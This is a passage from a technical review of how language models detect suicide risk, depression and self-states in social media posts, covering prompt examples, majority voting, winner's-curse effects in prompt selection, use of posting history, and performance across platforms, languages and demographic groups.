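The study tested how well three models detected suicide risk from sentences that psychiatric patients had completed about themselves. It measured the chance that a model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient at risk than to one not at risk; guessing would score 0.5. Adding examples to the prompt raised the weakest model's result by 0.069, bringing it close to the other two, whose results changed by less than 0.01. With only three models in each comparison, this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that examples help most when the instructions alone are not enough for a model to do the task well.

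The relevance of the examples seems to matter more than their number. In the political texts, random examples lowered the F1 score in all 12 comparisons that Mishra and colleagues made, while examples similar to the text being classified raised Mistral's score on violence reports from 0.548 to 0.774. Much of that gain required no understanding of the definitions, since on the two datasets with large gains, copying the most common label among the similar examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. Similar posts helped far less in the 2026 task, perhaps because the team had only 20 users' timelines to search, so even the closest match may not have been very similar.

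Examples in the prompt can also mislead the model. Arcan and Niland took theirs from interviews in which each extract carried the person's overall score, so the passage labelled as the most severe depression was mostly cheerful. When Mishra's team changed the labels on a fixed set of examples, the models' answers shifted towards the new labels, so a single badly chosen example could outweigh a careful definition.

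On the suicide-forum posts, adding examples to the prompt improved Claude's ordering of posts by seriousness more than it improved the exact labels. With 32 examples instead of none, Claude's average error fell from 0.53 levels to 0.44, but macro F1, the headline score, barely changed even with 64. The better ordering would help a moderator who wants the most serious posts at the top of a queue.

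### Trading misses for false alarms

A prompt can also tell the model which kind of mistake to prefer. *Beyond the Flag* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with three versions of its clinical prompt: the standard version, one that put more emphasis on urgency and protective factors, and one that added the instruction "when in doubt, classify higher".

| Version | Macro F1, four levels | F1 for the two higher levels |
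|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.508 | 0.776 |
| Urgency and protective factors | 0.512 | 0.780 |
| "When in doubt, classify higher" | 0.526 | 0.818 |

The confidence intervals for macro F1 overlap heavily, so the versions of the prompt may work equally well for telling the four levels apart. But the cautious instruction reduced the average error from 0.62 to 0.58 levels, which suggests that ratings under the standard prompt were too low.

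The last column needs care, because 335 of the 516 posts belong to the two higher levels. A program that put every post there would have a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 1, and its F1 would be

2 × 0.65 × 1 / (0.65 + 1) = 0.79

That is slightly better than the standard prompt. On a set of posts like this one, a prompt that pushes the model towards higher risk ratings can raise F1 without improving its judgement. If only one post in ten were high-risk, the same program would score 0.18, and the cautious wording might well do more harm than good.

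The three versions also share a source, a psychiatrist who wrote the severity criteria and the clinical prompt, then labelled all the posts. Although he wrote the prompt first, it is in the labeller's own words, which gives it an advantage that another clinic's prompt would lack.

Adding examples to a prompt can reduce false alarms in which the model labels general signs of depression or anxiety as suicidal language. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports that prompts without examples did not clearly separate the two. The researchers switched to a prompt with eight labelled examples, though they had tried the earlier prompts on only a few texts. Kim's prompt for the CLPsych posts urged the model to look for signs of coping, which made it find more of them but miss some signs of distress.

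To measure how a prompt's wording trades misses against false alarms, researchers would have to report both for each wording on the same posts, including plenty with nothing wrong in them. They cannot tell from a single F1 or recall score whether a new wording improved the model's judgement or only made it more likely to flag posts.

### Majority voting

A team can combine the answers from several prompts instead of looking for a single best one. The winning 2026 entry combined seven predictions from three models and different kinds of prompt. It scored 0.442, against 0.416 for a single Gemma prompt, and that gain reflects the variety of wordings as well as the mix of models.

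Voting works when mistakes are scattered. Suppose three runs each judge a post correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five runs, the figure is 0.837. But voting favors the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong, so if each run is right only 40% of the time on some difficult kind of post, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time.

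A majority vote can also score lower than the best single model, because the other models can outvote it. On the suicide-forum posts, a vote across models from different companies had a macro F1 of 0.542, compared with 0.562 for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. In the table of worked examples, the vote without examples scored 0.330, compared with 0.340 for gpt-oss alone.

Requiring more votes to flag a post reduces false alarms but increases misses. This table assumes three independent runs, each flagging 80% of the posts that should be flagged and 20% of those that should not.

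| Rule | Posts flagged that need it | Posts flagged that do not |
|---|---|---|
| One run alone | 80% | 20% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 49% |
| At least two | 90% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 1% |

Real models share many of their errors, so the gains are smaller in practice. Still, a service can adjust this rule and check the result, which is harder with a phrase like "when in doubt".

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

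Teams usually try several prompts, score them all on the same labelled posts and report the highest score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why that score is too high. Every score is partly luck, because some prompts happen to suit the posts in the sample. The prompt with the highest score therefore tends to be lucky as well as good, which statisticians call the winner's curse, and the luck will not carry over to new posts.

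Picking the prompt that scores best on a small set of posts can overstate how accurate that prompt is. As a rough estimate, suppose ten prompts would each label 70% of posts correctly in the long run. On 94 posts, chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 94), or about 0.047. Some of this variation is shared, because an easy set of posts raises every prompt's score. If half of the variance is shared, the part that differs between prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.033. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top prompt will score about 75% on average, five points above its true accuracy.

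Experiments support this reasoning. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) scored rewritten prompts on small sets of 8 to 256 items and compared the winning prompts' gains on those sets with their gains on separate items. The gains on the separate items were smaller, by about as much as random noise would predict. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) proves that the possible overstatement grows with √(κ/k), where k is the number of labelled items used for scoring and κ measures how strongly the choice of prompt depends on them. Halving the possible overstatement therefore takes four times as many labelled items, which are hard to obtain when trained annotators have to mark each post.

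*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most published scores for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, were above the median score across plausible prompts. A developer who reports results from the prompt that worked best in development will produce this pattern without intending to cheat.

Some of the same luck probably raised the CLPsych scores. Chan's winning 0.637 was the best of the team's three official runs and the best in the competition, so the same prompt would probably score somewhat lower on ten new users. Luck is more obvious in the highest score in the 2026 table, Gemma's 0.368 with one similar post, because the score drops to 0.326 with two. There is no good reason why a second relevant example should lower the score that much, and the highest of 40 scores is likely to have benefited from luck. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues sensibly entered a different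 Gemma prompt, the one with three passages for each category.

Revising a prompt without labelled posts does not reliably improve it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which 20 people repeatedly revised their prompts with no correct answers to check against. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy of their labels. A clinic that wants to adapt a prompt therefore needs labelled posts from two separate groups of people, using one group's posts to choose the wording and the other's to measure how well it works. It should also publish the scores of the wordings it rejected, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the wording.

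## How much of the surrounding text should the model see?

A therapist who meets a patient every week interprets each remark in light of what the patient has said before. Most of the systems described so far received only one post, and some received only one sentence. Developers can also give a model the sentences before the one it is labelling, the whole post, the last few posts or the user's full timeline.

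Language models generally have room for a user's whole timeline. The 2025 training timelines average about 11 posts of 134 tokens, or roughly 1,500 tokens per user, and Tseriotou and colleagues report that 58% of the language models in the teams' best entries could accept more than 100,000 tokens. It is less clear that models use the extra text well.

### How context changes a label

In the invented post about the new job, "we both cried" reads as distress on its own but as healthy sadness next to the talk with the sister. If it were a separate sentence, a model that gets one sentence at a time would probably label it maladaptive, and adding the previous sentence would be enough to correct the error. The rest of the post explains what was hard but doesn't change the label.

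Earlier posts might change how an annotator reads a post about the writer's talk with their sister. If the writer said in April that they never told their family anything, the talk looks like a real step forward. But if the last four posts each described a Sunday visit that ended in tears and a Monday off sick, the annotator might doubt that the visits were helping.

Whether a behaviour is maladaptive also depends on the person's circumstances. In *Who We Are, Where We Are*, Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) give the example of constant watchfulness, which can keep a soldier alive in combat but does harm in a classroom. Similarly, "I check the locks three times a night" may describe a sensible precaution if the writer's violent ex-partner still has a key, but a maladaptive habit if the writer has no such reason.

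People who label single sentences need context too. In one task of the yearly competition described in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025), which covers early detection of mental-health risks, systems rank sentences by how well they show a symptom of depression. The organisers now show their assessors the sentences before and after each one, because single sentences had proved ambiguous. It is less certain that nearby sentences help models. Kim's sentence labels improved only slightly when the prompt included them, and other material had been added to that prompt as well.

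### One post or five

The CLPsych 2025 organisers ran two of their baselines on the current post alone, then on five posts, the current one and recent ones. The table gives recall, with weighted recall in brackets. As before, the first row's maladaptive figures are in the corrected order.

| Baseline | Posts shown | Overall | Adaptive | Maladaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 1 | 0.36 (0.34) | 0.31 (0.29) | 0.41 (0.38) |
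| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 5 | 0.50 (0.26) | 0.37 (0.25) | 0.63 (0.27) |
| BART, fine-tuned | 1 | 0.40 (0.38) | 0.47 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.30) |
| BART, fine-tuned | 5 | 0.26 (0.26) | 0.28 (0.28) | 0.24 (0.24) |

With five posts in the prompt, Llama's maladaptive recall rose by more than half, but its weighted recall, which penalises surplus text, fell from 0.38 to 0.27. The ratio of recall to weighted recall suggests that the model went from marking about as much maladaptive text as the experts to marking 2.3 times as much. Some of the surplus may have come from earlier posts, which a model can easily quote when they are in its prompt. Plain recall doesn't penalise this, so the higher recall doesn't show that the model understood the current post any better.

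BART got worse on every measure. It had to produce spans from the last post only, so about four-fifths of its input was now background, which it had to learn to ignore from the same few hundred training posts. It missed evidence that it had found when given only one post. It wasn't marking too much text, since its recall and weighted recall are identical.

The well-being ratings show more clearly how the extra posts affected Llama. Two annotators rated well-being from 1 to 10, based on the Global Assessment of Functioning, an older clinical scale of social, occupational and psychological functioning. They also took earlier posts into account, so a model that saw those posts should have had an advantage. Their ratings correlated well, at 0.79. The table gives mean squared errors, where lower is better.

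| Baseline | Posts shown | All posts | Minimal impairment (7–10) | Impaired (5–6) | Serious impairment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 1 | 4.22 | 3.20 | 3.66 | 4.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 5 | 4.46 | 7.06 | 3.20 | 1.67 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1 | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| BiLSTM on BERT features | 5 | 4.56 | 5.34 | 1.01 | 5.68 |

Llama's overall error hardly changed, but its typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from about 2.2 points to 1.3 on the most troubled posts and rose from 1.8 to 2.7 on posts by people who were doing well.

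A general shift towards lower ratings would produce this pattern. Suppose a model rates one post 5 when the experts gave it 3, and another 7 when they gave it 8. If it lowers both ratings by two points, the first squared error drops from 4 to 0 and the second rises from 1 to 9. The organisers didn't publish the model's average ratings, so the shift is an inference, but it fits the results of the evidence task, where the same model marked far more maladaptive text when it had five posts. Five posts from a mental-health forum are likely to contain something bleak, and the bleakest passage may have determined the model's rating.

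The BiLSTM, a small network that processes posts in order, failed differently. Its error was very low in the middle band and high at both ends, which would happen if it rated nearly everyone around 5 or 6.

Tseriotou and colleagues think that earlier posts didn't help because the score depends only weakly on what came before. The score changed by 0.91 points on average between consecutive posts, and jumps of two points or more were rare. This explanation isn't entirely satisfying, because if a score changes slowly, several posts give readings of nearly the same value, and combining them should reduce the error. The problem may be more in how these models combined the posts.

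Soni's team also had a disappointing result when it fine-tuned HaRT, a language model that processes a user's past posts in sequence and builds up a representation of the person. On posts the team held back from training, HaRT's squared error was 1.83, compared with 2.17 for a simple model using features from psychological theory, such as signs of resilience and how much adversity a situation involved. But the simple model did better on the official test. With 30 users to learn from, a model that represents each person could easily memorise them.

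### Finding the moment when someone changes

Some questions can't be answered from a single post. In the 2026 task, Ali and colleagues asked systems to find two kinds of moments of change. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* defines a switch as a substantial and sudden change in well-being between two consecutive posts, and an escalation as a gradual intensification of mood over several. It would be a switch if the invented writer posted on Tuesday about a good first week and on Thursday that everything is ruined. It would be an escalation if they skipped one lunch, then every lunch, then a day of work.

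A system decides separately whether each post shows a switch and whether it shows an escalation. According to Buyanov and colleagues, the organisers score these decisions twice, once over all posts pooled together and once timeline by timeline. The final score combines the two.

| System | Method | Combined macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.272 |
| Organisers' baseline | Llama labels each post, then a fixed rule turns the labels into well-being scores and changes | 0.365 |
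| Buyanov and colleagues | BiLSTM | 0.372 |
| Team MKC | Fine-tuned Qwen 4B, current and previous post | 0.55 |
| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues (CUNY) | Classifiers using labels from language models, wider windows | 0.572 |
| Organisers' baseline | TempoFormer, fine-tuned | 0.572 |

The CUNY team used language models to label each post separately with the elements present and the strength of each self-state. It then used conventional classifiers to look for changes in those numbers across a window of neighbouring posts. The classifiers received only a handful of figures per post, not the text. This approach matched TempoFormer, which accounts for the time between posts. The organisers' first two baselines, which both use Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that dividing the task this way helps even with a weak model.

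Ziaei Bideh and colleagues tried windows that reached zero, one, two or three posts from the target, and on their held-back users wider was consistently better. In their second official entry they used a window of two for switches and three for escalations. In the third they used three for both, and let the escalation detector use the posts that came after the target as well as those before it. The F1 for escalations, counted over all posts, rose from 0.565 to 0.714. (The paper's text gives the earlier figure as 0.585, but 0.565 is the one that matches its precision and recall.)

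The team attributes the improvement to the later posts and the adjusted windows. But it also replaced the classifier and added a count of the elements in each post, and the count may explain most of the gain. On the held-back users, escalation detectors with the count averaged 0.706 and those without it averaged about 0.54, a gap slightly larger than the improvement on the test. The paper includes no comparison that changes only the later posts.

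For switches, including later posts lowered the score slightly, from 0.490 to 0.472. The final switch detector therefore used only earlier posts as context. It found 71% of the switches, but only a third of the posts it flagged were real switches.

A researcher studying old timelines or a therapist reviewing the past month can use later posts, but a live system helping a moderator decide what to do tonight can't. CUNY's 0.572 is therefore a score for retrospective analysis. Even the switch detector might need changes before it could run live, since the team describes one of its features as the difference between the target post and the next.

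Team MKC's 0.55 is a better guide to live use, because its model used only the current post and the one before. The team chose this small window because it had about 500 training examples and found that models that take in longer stretches of text tend to overfit, meaning they learn chance features of the training posts. An eight-billion-parameter version also scored lower than the four-billion-parameter one (0.49 against 0.53). These results suggest that leaving out later posts lowers the score very little, though the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

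### Why long histories confuse models

The simplest way to provide context is to prompt the model with everything a user has posted, but this works badly. In *LiFT*, Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) gave five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters the earlier posts in a timeline and asked whether the current post showed a switch, an escalation or neither. On Reddit posts, macro F1 ranged from 0.11 to 0.39. They cite earlier findings that long inputs distract models, that models give too much weight to recent text, and that the position of a fact in the prompt affects whether models use it.

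Their remedy, LiFT, trains a model on sequences of increasing length and difficulty and adds signals that mark how far back each item is. None of the training sequences came from the Reddit set, yet scores there rose to between 0.26 and 0.40. Those scores are still unimpressive, because a program that always answered "neither" would average 0.30 if 80% of posts showed no change (an F1 of 0.89 for that answer and zero for the other two).

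A second experiment gives a better idea of what the training changed. The researchers shuffled the earlier posts in 150 examples from TalkLife, a peer-support platform, and copied the model's internal activity for the shuffled posts into a run with the posts in the right order. This harmed the LiFT version of the model much more than the ordinary one. The ordinary model apparently made little use of the order of events, which is needed to tell a recovery from a decline.

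Another option is to condense the history first, but whether this helps seems to depend on the model. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues had models summarise a sequence of posts either directly or from a short summary of each post. Using the short summaries raised Gemma 2 9B's consistency with the experts' summaries from 0.709 to about 0.738. With gpt-oss-120b, on different posts, the same approach scored 0.722, against 0.797 for a prompt with the full text and two worked examples. The larger model could evidently handle the full text, and the short summaries left out details it needed.

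### What other people in the conversation add

Context can also come from other people. If someone asks "Is there anyone you could ring tonight?" and the user replies "Not really", the reply can't be understood without the question. The eRisk organisers changed their early-detection task in 2025 to account for cases like this. Instead of only the user's own messages, systems now get whole Reddit threads, one at a time, and after each thread they must decide whether to raise an alert that the user is depressed. An alert is final, but a system that hasn't raised one can still do so after a later thread. CLEF, the conference that hosts eRisk, kept the task for 2026.

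Larrayoz, Casillas and Pérez (2025), in *Leveraging Conversational Context and Semantic Relabeling for Early Depression Detection*, tested whether other people's messages in a thread help detect depression in a user. Their fine-tuned classifier scored each message separately for signs of depression, and the system raised an alert when a running average of the scores passed a threshold. When they averaged the scores of all the messages in a thread instead of only the user's own, precision rose from 0.43 to 0.53, while recall stayed almost the same (0.79 and 0.78).

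The classifier still scored each message alone, so this result doesn't mean that it understood replies like "Not really". Other people's messages may reveal what kind of thread the user has joined. Averaging more messages also steadies the score, which would prevent some hasty alerts in the first few threads. The rankings support the averaging explanation. Each system also had to rank all users by risk, and the rankings were scored from 0 to 1 by how near the top they placed the depressed users. The two versions scored about the same after 100 threads (0.72 and 0.74) and after 1,000 (0.64 and 0.62).

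Taking the maximum score in a thread instead of the average worked poorly, with recall reaching 1.00 but precision falling to 0.15. Threads in the test averaged 45 to 65 comments, so one gloomy remark, possibly by someone else, was often enough to trigger an alert. Llama may have done something similar when it had five posts to rate.

### Acting now or waiting for another post

The eRisk test set had 102 users with depression and 807 without. The best run, by the team HIT-SCIR, found 94% of the depressed users with a precision of 0.77, after a median of eight threads. A faster run by the same team found 96% with a precision of 0.72, after a median of four threads. The slower run missed about two more depressed users but wrongly flagged about nine fewer users without depression. Several systems flagged every user almost immediately, so their recall was perfect but their precision was 0.11,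 the share of depressed users in the test set.

To combine accuracy and speed in one figure, the organisers multiply F1 by a speed factor. An alert after k threads costs

penalty = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1)))

and the speed factor is 1 minus the median penalty over the correct alerts. The penalty is zero for an alert after the first thread, about 0.01 after four, 0.03 after eight, and reaches one half only after about 142. HIT-SCIR's slower run therefore comes out slightly ahead, 0.82 to 0.81.

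How much a delay of four threads matters depends on what happens in the meantime. The depressed users in the test averaged 398 threads over about 1,695 days, or roughly one every four days, so four more threads take about 17 days. An older eRisk measure, which heavily penalises alerts that come later than about the fifth thread, gives the faster run a lower error (0.06 against 0.09). The measures rank the runs differently because they penalise delay differently, and the right penalty depends on what the alert is for.

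More history also helps less and less. Parapar and colleagues report rankings after 1, 100, 500 and 1,000 threads, for which HIT-SCIR scored 0.58, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90 on the same scale as before. Other systems got worse as posts accumulated. After one thread, nine of the ten users whom UET-Psyche-Warriors ranked as most at risk were depressed, but after 500 threads, none of the top ten were depressed in most of that team's runs. Old posts can apparently overwhelm a system that cannot discount them well.

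A simple calculation shows why there may be a best amount of history. Suppose a system rates each post with a typical error of 1.4 points, as the best CLPsych 2025 entry did, and the errors are independent. Averaging the last k ratings reduces this error to 1.4/√k. But if the person's well-being is falling by d points per post, the average lags behind by d(k − 1)/2 points, so the typical error is

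√(1.4²/k + (d(k − 1)/2)²)

| Well-being | 1 post | 2 posts | 3 posts | 5 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Falling by half a point per post | 1.40 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Falling by one point per post | 1.40 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 2.10 |

Averaging five posts works much better than using one when a person's state is steady, but worse when the person is in rapid decline, because the average makes them look better off than they are. A system that weights recent posts more heavily, or estimates the trend as well as the level, would lag less. The gains from averaging would be smaller in practice than in the table because real errors aren't fully independent.

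A service could also use different amounts of history for different purposes. If a post contains a goodbye or mentions a suicide method, someone should respond at once, whatever the earlier posts contain. A slow withdrawal from colleagues is easy to miss in any single post, so in that case a system has good reason to wait for the next one.

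## Do the results hold for other people, platforms and languages?

The CLPsych scores are based on English posts by people who chose to write about their troubles on forums meant for that purpose. More than half of the training posts contained evidence of a self-state. On a general platform, most posts are about other things, and people who feel bad may only hint at it.

The 2025 test set also has only ten users. If recall varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over ten users would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.26 × 0.15 / √10 = 0.11. The winning system scored 0.64, so its true average might be between 0.53 and 0.75. This range applies only to other users of the same forums.

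Researchers had doubts about such scores before the CLPsych tasks on self-states. In 2019, Ernala and colleagues trained classifiers on people whose online activity suggested schizophrenia, for example because they mentioned a diagnosis. The classifiers did well on similar people but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. In 2020, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze found that depression classifiers often lost accuracy when they were trained on Twitter data and tested on Reddit data, or the reverse. In 2024, Rai, Stade and colleagues reported in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* that a model could predict depression from White people's Facebook posts but not from Black people's.

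### Lines that mislead a model

Some text looks like evidence of a maladaptive state but isn't. All the lines in this table are invented, including the song.

| Line | What it is | What a model might report |
|---|---|---|
| "One more budget meeting and I will simply pass away." | A joke | Hopelessness |
| "'Leave the porch light off, I was never coming home' has been in my head all day." | A song lyric | Withdrawal |
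| "My old coach said I'd never amount to anything. I think of him at every finish line." | Quoted speech | Self-criticism |
| "That last episode destroyed me, I'm deceased." | Slang for enjoyment | Despair |
| "My brother hasn't left his room since June and thinks we all hate him." | A report about someone else | Avoidance, and a belief that others are hostile |

More context would help with the coach example, because the second sentence shows that the writer proved him wrong. It wouldn't help with the song lyric unless the model recognised the song or noticed the quotation marks. Lines like these also appear on mental-health forums, but sincere distress is common there, so a model that takes everything literally will be right more often than elsewhere.

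### Moving to another platform

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four small language models on about 35,600 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. On other posts from the same collection, the models ranked a post with a given label above one without it at least 98% of the time (an AUC of at least 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5). The AUC fell to about 0.60 on tweets and to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments, excluding one model that had already trained on those comments.

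The labels may explain much of the drop. The tweets and comments came with emotion labels, which the researchers converted into conditions, with sadness becoming depression and anger becoming stress. A comment from someone who is sad about a football result therefore counts as depression, and a model that sensibly doesn't flag it is marked wrong. Pall and Yadav regrouped the labels in three other ways and found similar drops, but every version still treated passing emotions as signs of a condition.

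The posts in the original collection were also longer, averaging 118 words, compared with 19 for the tweets and 14 for the Reddit comments. The CLPsych posts are fairly long too, so systems built on them may also struggle with short messages.

On tweets, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Pall and Yadav corrected most of this overconfidence by rescaling the confidence scores with labelled examples (625 comments or 286 tweets), but the models still ranked posts just as poorly. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved the ranking, raising the AUC by 0.22 on average. Some of that gain probably came from the models learning what the new labels meant.

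### From English adults to Dutch teenagers

In *Signs of Struggle*, a study at Delft University of Technology, Kuber, Liscio and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing who is writing. They trained models to detect cognitive distortions in 2,526 English questions that people had sent to therapists. They then tested the models on questions from the same set, on Dutch machine translations of those questions, and on 450 posts from the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support service for people aged 8 to 18.

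The table gives weighted F1, which averages the scores for posts with and without a distortion, weighting each by how common it is. The prompted models had no training on the English questions.

| Method | English | Translated into Dutch | Dutch teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short prompt | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
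| Llama 3.1 8B, long prompt | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Random answers | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Translation made little difference, but on the teenagers' posts every method scored about the same as random answers, or worse. The researchers attribute this to register, the way a group writes. Adults explained their problems to a therapist at length, while teenagers wrote short, informal posts to each other. Age, audience and style changed together, so we can't tell from this study which mattered most.

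Kuber's master's thesis, also called *Signs of Struggle* (Kuber, 2025), breaks the results down further. The table shows how many of the teenagers' posts each model flagged.

| Model | Posts with a distortion flagged | Posts without one flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, short prompt | 85% | 81% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on English only | 93% | 67% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, adapted with Dutch posts | 67% | 26% |

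Llama flagged nearly every post, although it was instructed to answer "yes" only in unambiguous cases. The English-trained XLM-RoBERTa was better than its F1 score indicates, since it flagged distorted posts considerably more often than others. Its main fault was false alarms, and it missed only 7% of the distorted posts. The published paper warns that this model's low recall could mean missed distortions, but that recall is an average over distorted and undistorted posts.

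The training data may have contributed to the false alarms, since about 63% of the English questions contained a distortion, compared with 39% of the teenagers' posts. Raising the threshold for flagging a post might have fixed part of the problem without retraining.

The best method trained the model on English and Dutch posts together. It altered the model's internal representation of each post so that a second classifier could no longer identify which dataset the post came from, which pushed the model to rely on features that both datasets share. Weighted F1 rose to 0.73. The gap between the two columns widened from 26 to 41 percentage points, so the model got better at distinguishing distorted posts from the others, but it now missed a third of the distorted posts.

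As an easier alternative, the team had Llama rewrite the English questions in the style of a 14-year-old on the Dutch forum, but a model trained on these imitations scored only 0.49.

The answer key also has weaknesses. Two annotators labelled the first 100 posts, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.52 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.88 afterwards. One of them then labelled the other 350 posts alone.

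The thesis also tested whether models could find the distorted sentences within a post. Prompted Llama had an F1 of 0.27 when it quoted these sentences from the whole post and 0.25 when it labelled sentences in a numbered list, so the form of the task made little difference. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.76 using XLM-RoBERTa's representations of each sentence.

The classifier's and Llama's results are not comparable. The classifier's published precision and recall are possible only if its test had equal numbers of distorted and undistorted sentences, but only 176 of the 2,587 Dutch sentences (7%) were distorted. The classifier found 78% of the distorted sentences and wrongly flagged 28% of the others. On the full set, those rates would give about 137 correct flags and 675 false ones, for a precision of 0.17 and an F1 of 0.28, about the same as Llama's.

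### The same post in two languages

A model can be about equally accurate in two languages and still make different mistakes in each. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort social media posts into four levels of depression, once in English and once in Chinese translation. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.446 in English and 0.433 in Chinese, but it underrated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3-32B, the counts were 46 and 17.

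The downward shift was largest for moderate and severe posts, where an underestimate matters most. The difference for Chinese speakers could be larger or smaller, because these posts were originally written in English. Xu and Hu cite research suggesting that people in East Asia more often express distress through bodily complaints. The MIND framework has no separate element for poor sleep or appetite, so annotators could also overlook distress expressed this way.

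Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, used eight datasets on depression or suicidal thoughts, made up of posts originally written in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.95, while Ministral, a model with eight billion parameters, scored between 0.21 and 0.51. This gap suggests that results from small models are a poor guide to what larger ones can do in these languages.

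However, some of the study's numbers look odd. The researchers also translated the posts into English and back, which lowered GPT-4o's score with the reasoning prompt by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Real measurements on different languages and datasets rarely agree so closely. These figures need checking before anyone uses them to decide whether translation is safe.

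Local training data may help in less widely supported languages. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 predicted PHQ-9 severity with 94.5% accuracy. But the model worked from screening conversations, which are probably much easier to score than social media posts on any topic.

### Dialect, race, gender and age

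*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion detection on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The labels treated as correct for those tweets came only from African American annotators who speak the dialect.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in tweets with many dialect features as in the others, and it missed joy four times as often. These differences did not show in its average scores, which were nearly the same for the dialect tweets (precision 0.57, recall 0.69) as for the whole set (0.55 and 0.70). A version of the model further trained on more diverse writing did only slightly better, with ratios of 2.6 for anger and 3.5 for joy.

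A system for detecting self-states could easily make both errors too, even though self-states are not the same as emotions. It might label banter as maladaptive contempt and miss adaptive feelings such as pride. Either error would make the writer seem worse off than they are.

Rai's finding points to a different danger, that models miss depression in Black people. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the result may depend on the setting. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep distress for private conversations. De Freitas also noted that the study used BERT and that newer models were trained on far more varied text. The second objection is easy to test with a newer model. If the first is right, a better model won't help much, because the evidence isn't in the posts.

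The results for gender and age are mixed. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) describes a 2024 test in which ten language models generally performed well across gender and age but less evenly across religion and nationality. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites work on spoken data where performance differed by age and gender.

Merely stating a patient's gender or race can change a model's answer. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model judged from hospital notes whether patients were at risk of depression. It rated women at higher risk than men when gender was stated, a difference of 3.6%, and Black patients at higher risk than white patients when race was stated, a difference of 4.3%. The racial difference is the opposite of the error in Rai's study, so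 a single correction for "bias against Black users" could make some systems worse.

Reddit users are mostly anonymous, which makes it hard to break the CLPsych scores down by any of these groups.

### Does the label match the person?

Even a perfect CLPsych score would show only that a model agrees with two trained students about a text. The students' well-being ratings depend partly on how someone functions socially and at work, but a post may mention neither. The tone of a post can also differ from the writer's overall state, as when someone who is severely depressed writes cheerfully about a holiday, or someone having an otherwise good day writes furiously about a landlord.

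What people write about also matters. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* reports in its title that the link between symptoms and language depends on whether the story is negative or positive. A model that sees only someone's happy posts may have little evidence for judging whether they are depressed.

A model's errors can add to the annotators' errors. Suppose the annotators' ratings correlate at 0.6 with a clinician's assessment of the writer, and a model's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the annotators'. If the model's errors are unrelated to the writer's true state, its correlation with the clinician is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A model that matched the annotators perfectly would reach only 0.6. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the correlation between annotators' ratings and clinicians'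 assessments for the CLPsych posts.

Recent work has not closed this gap. Gulino and Petrucci ran their depression index on 469,692 Reddit posts and found that it distinguished between communities. They take this as support for the method, but a program could tell a depression forum from another forum by topic alone. They leave the comparison with clinical samples to future work. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) also treats the clinical validity of such models as an open question.

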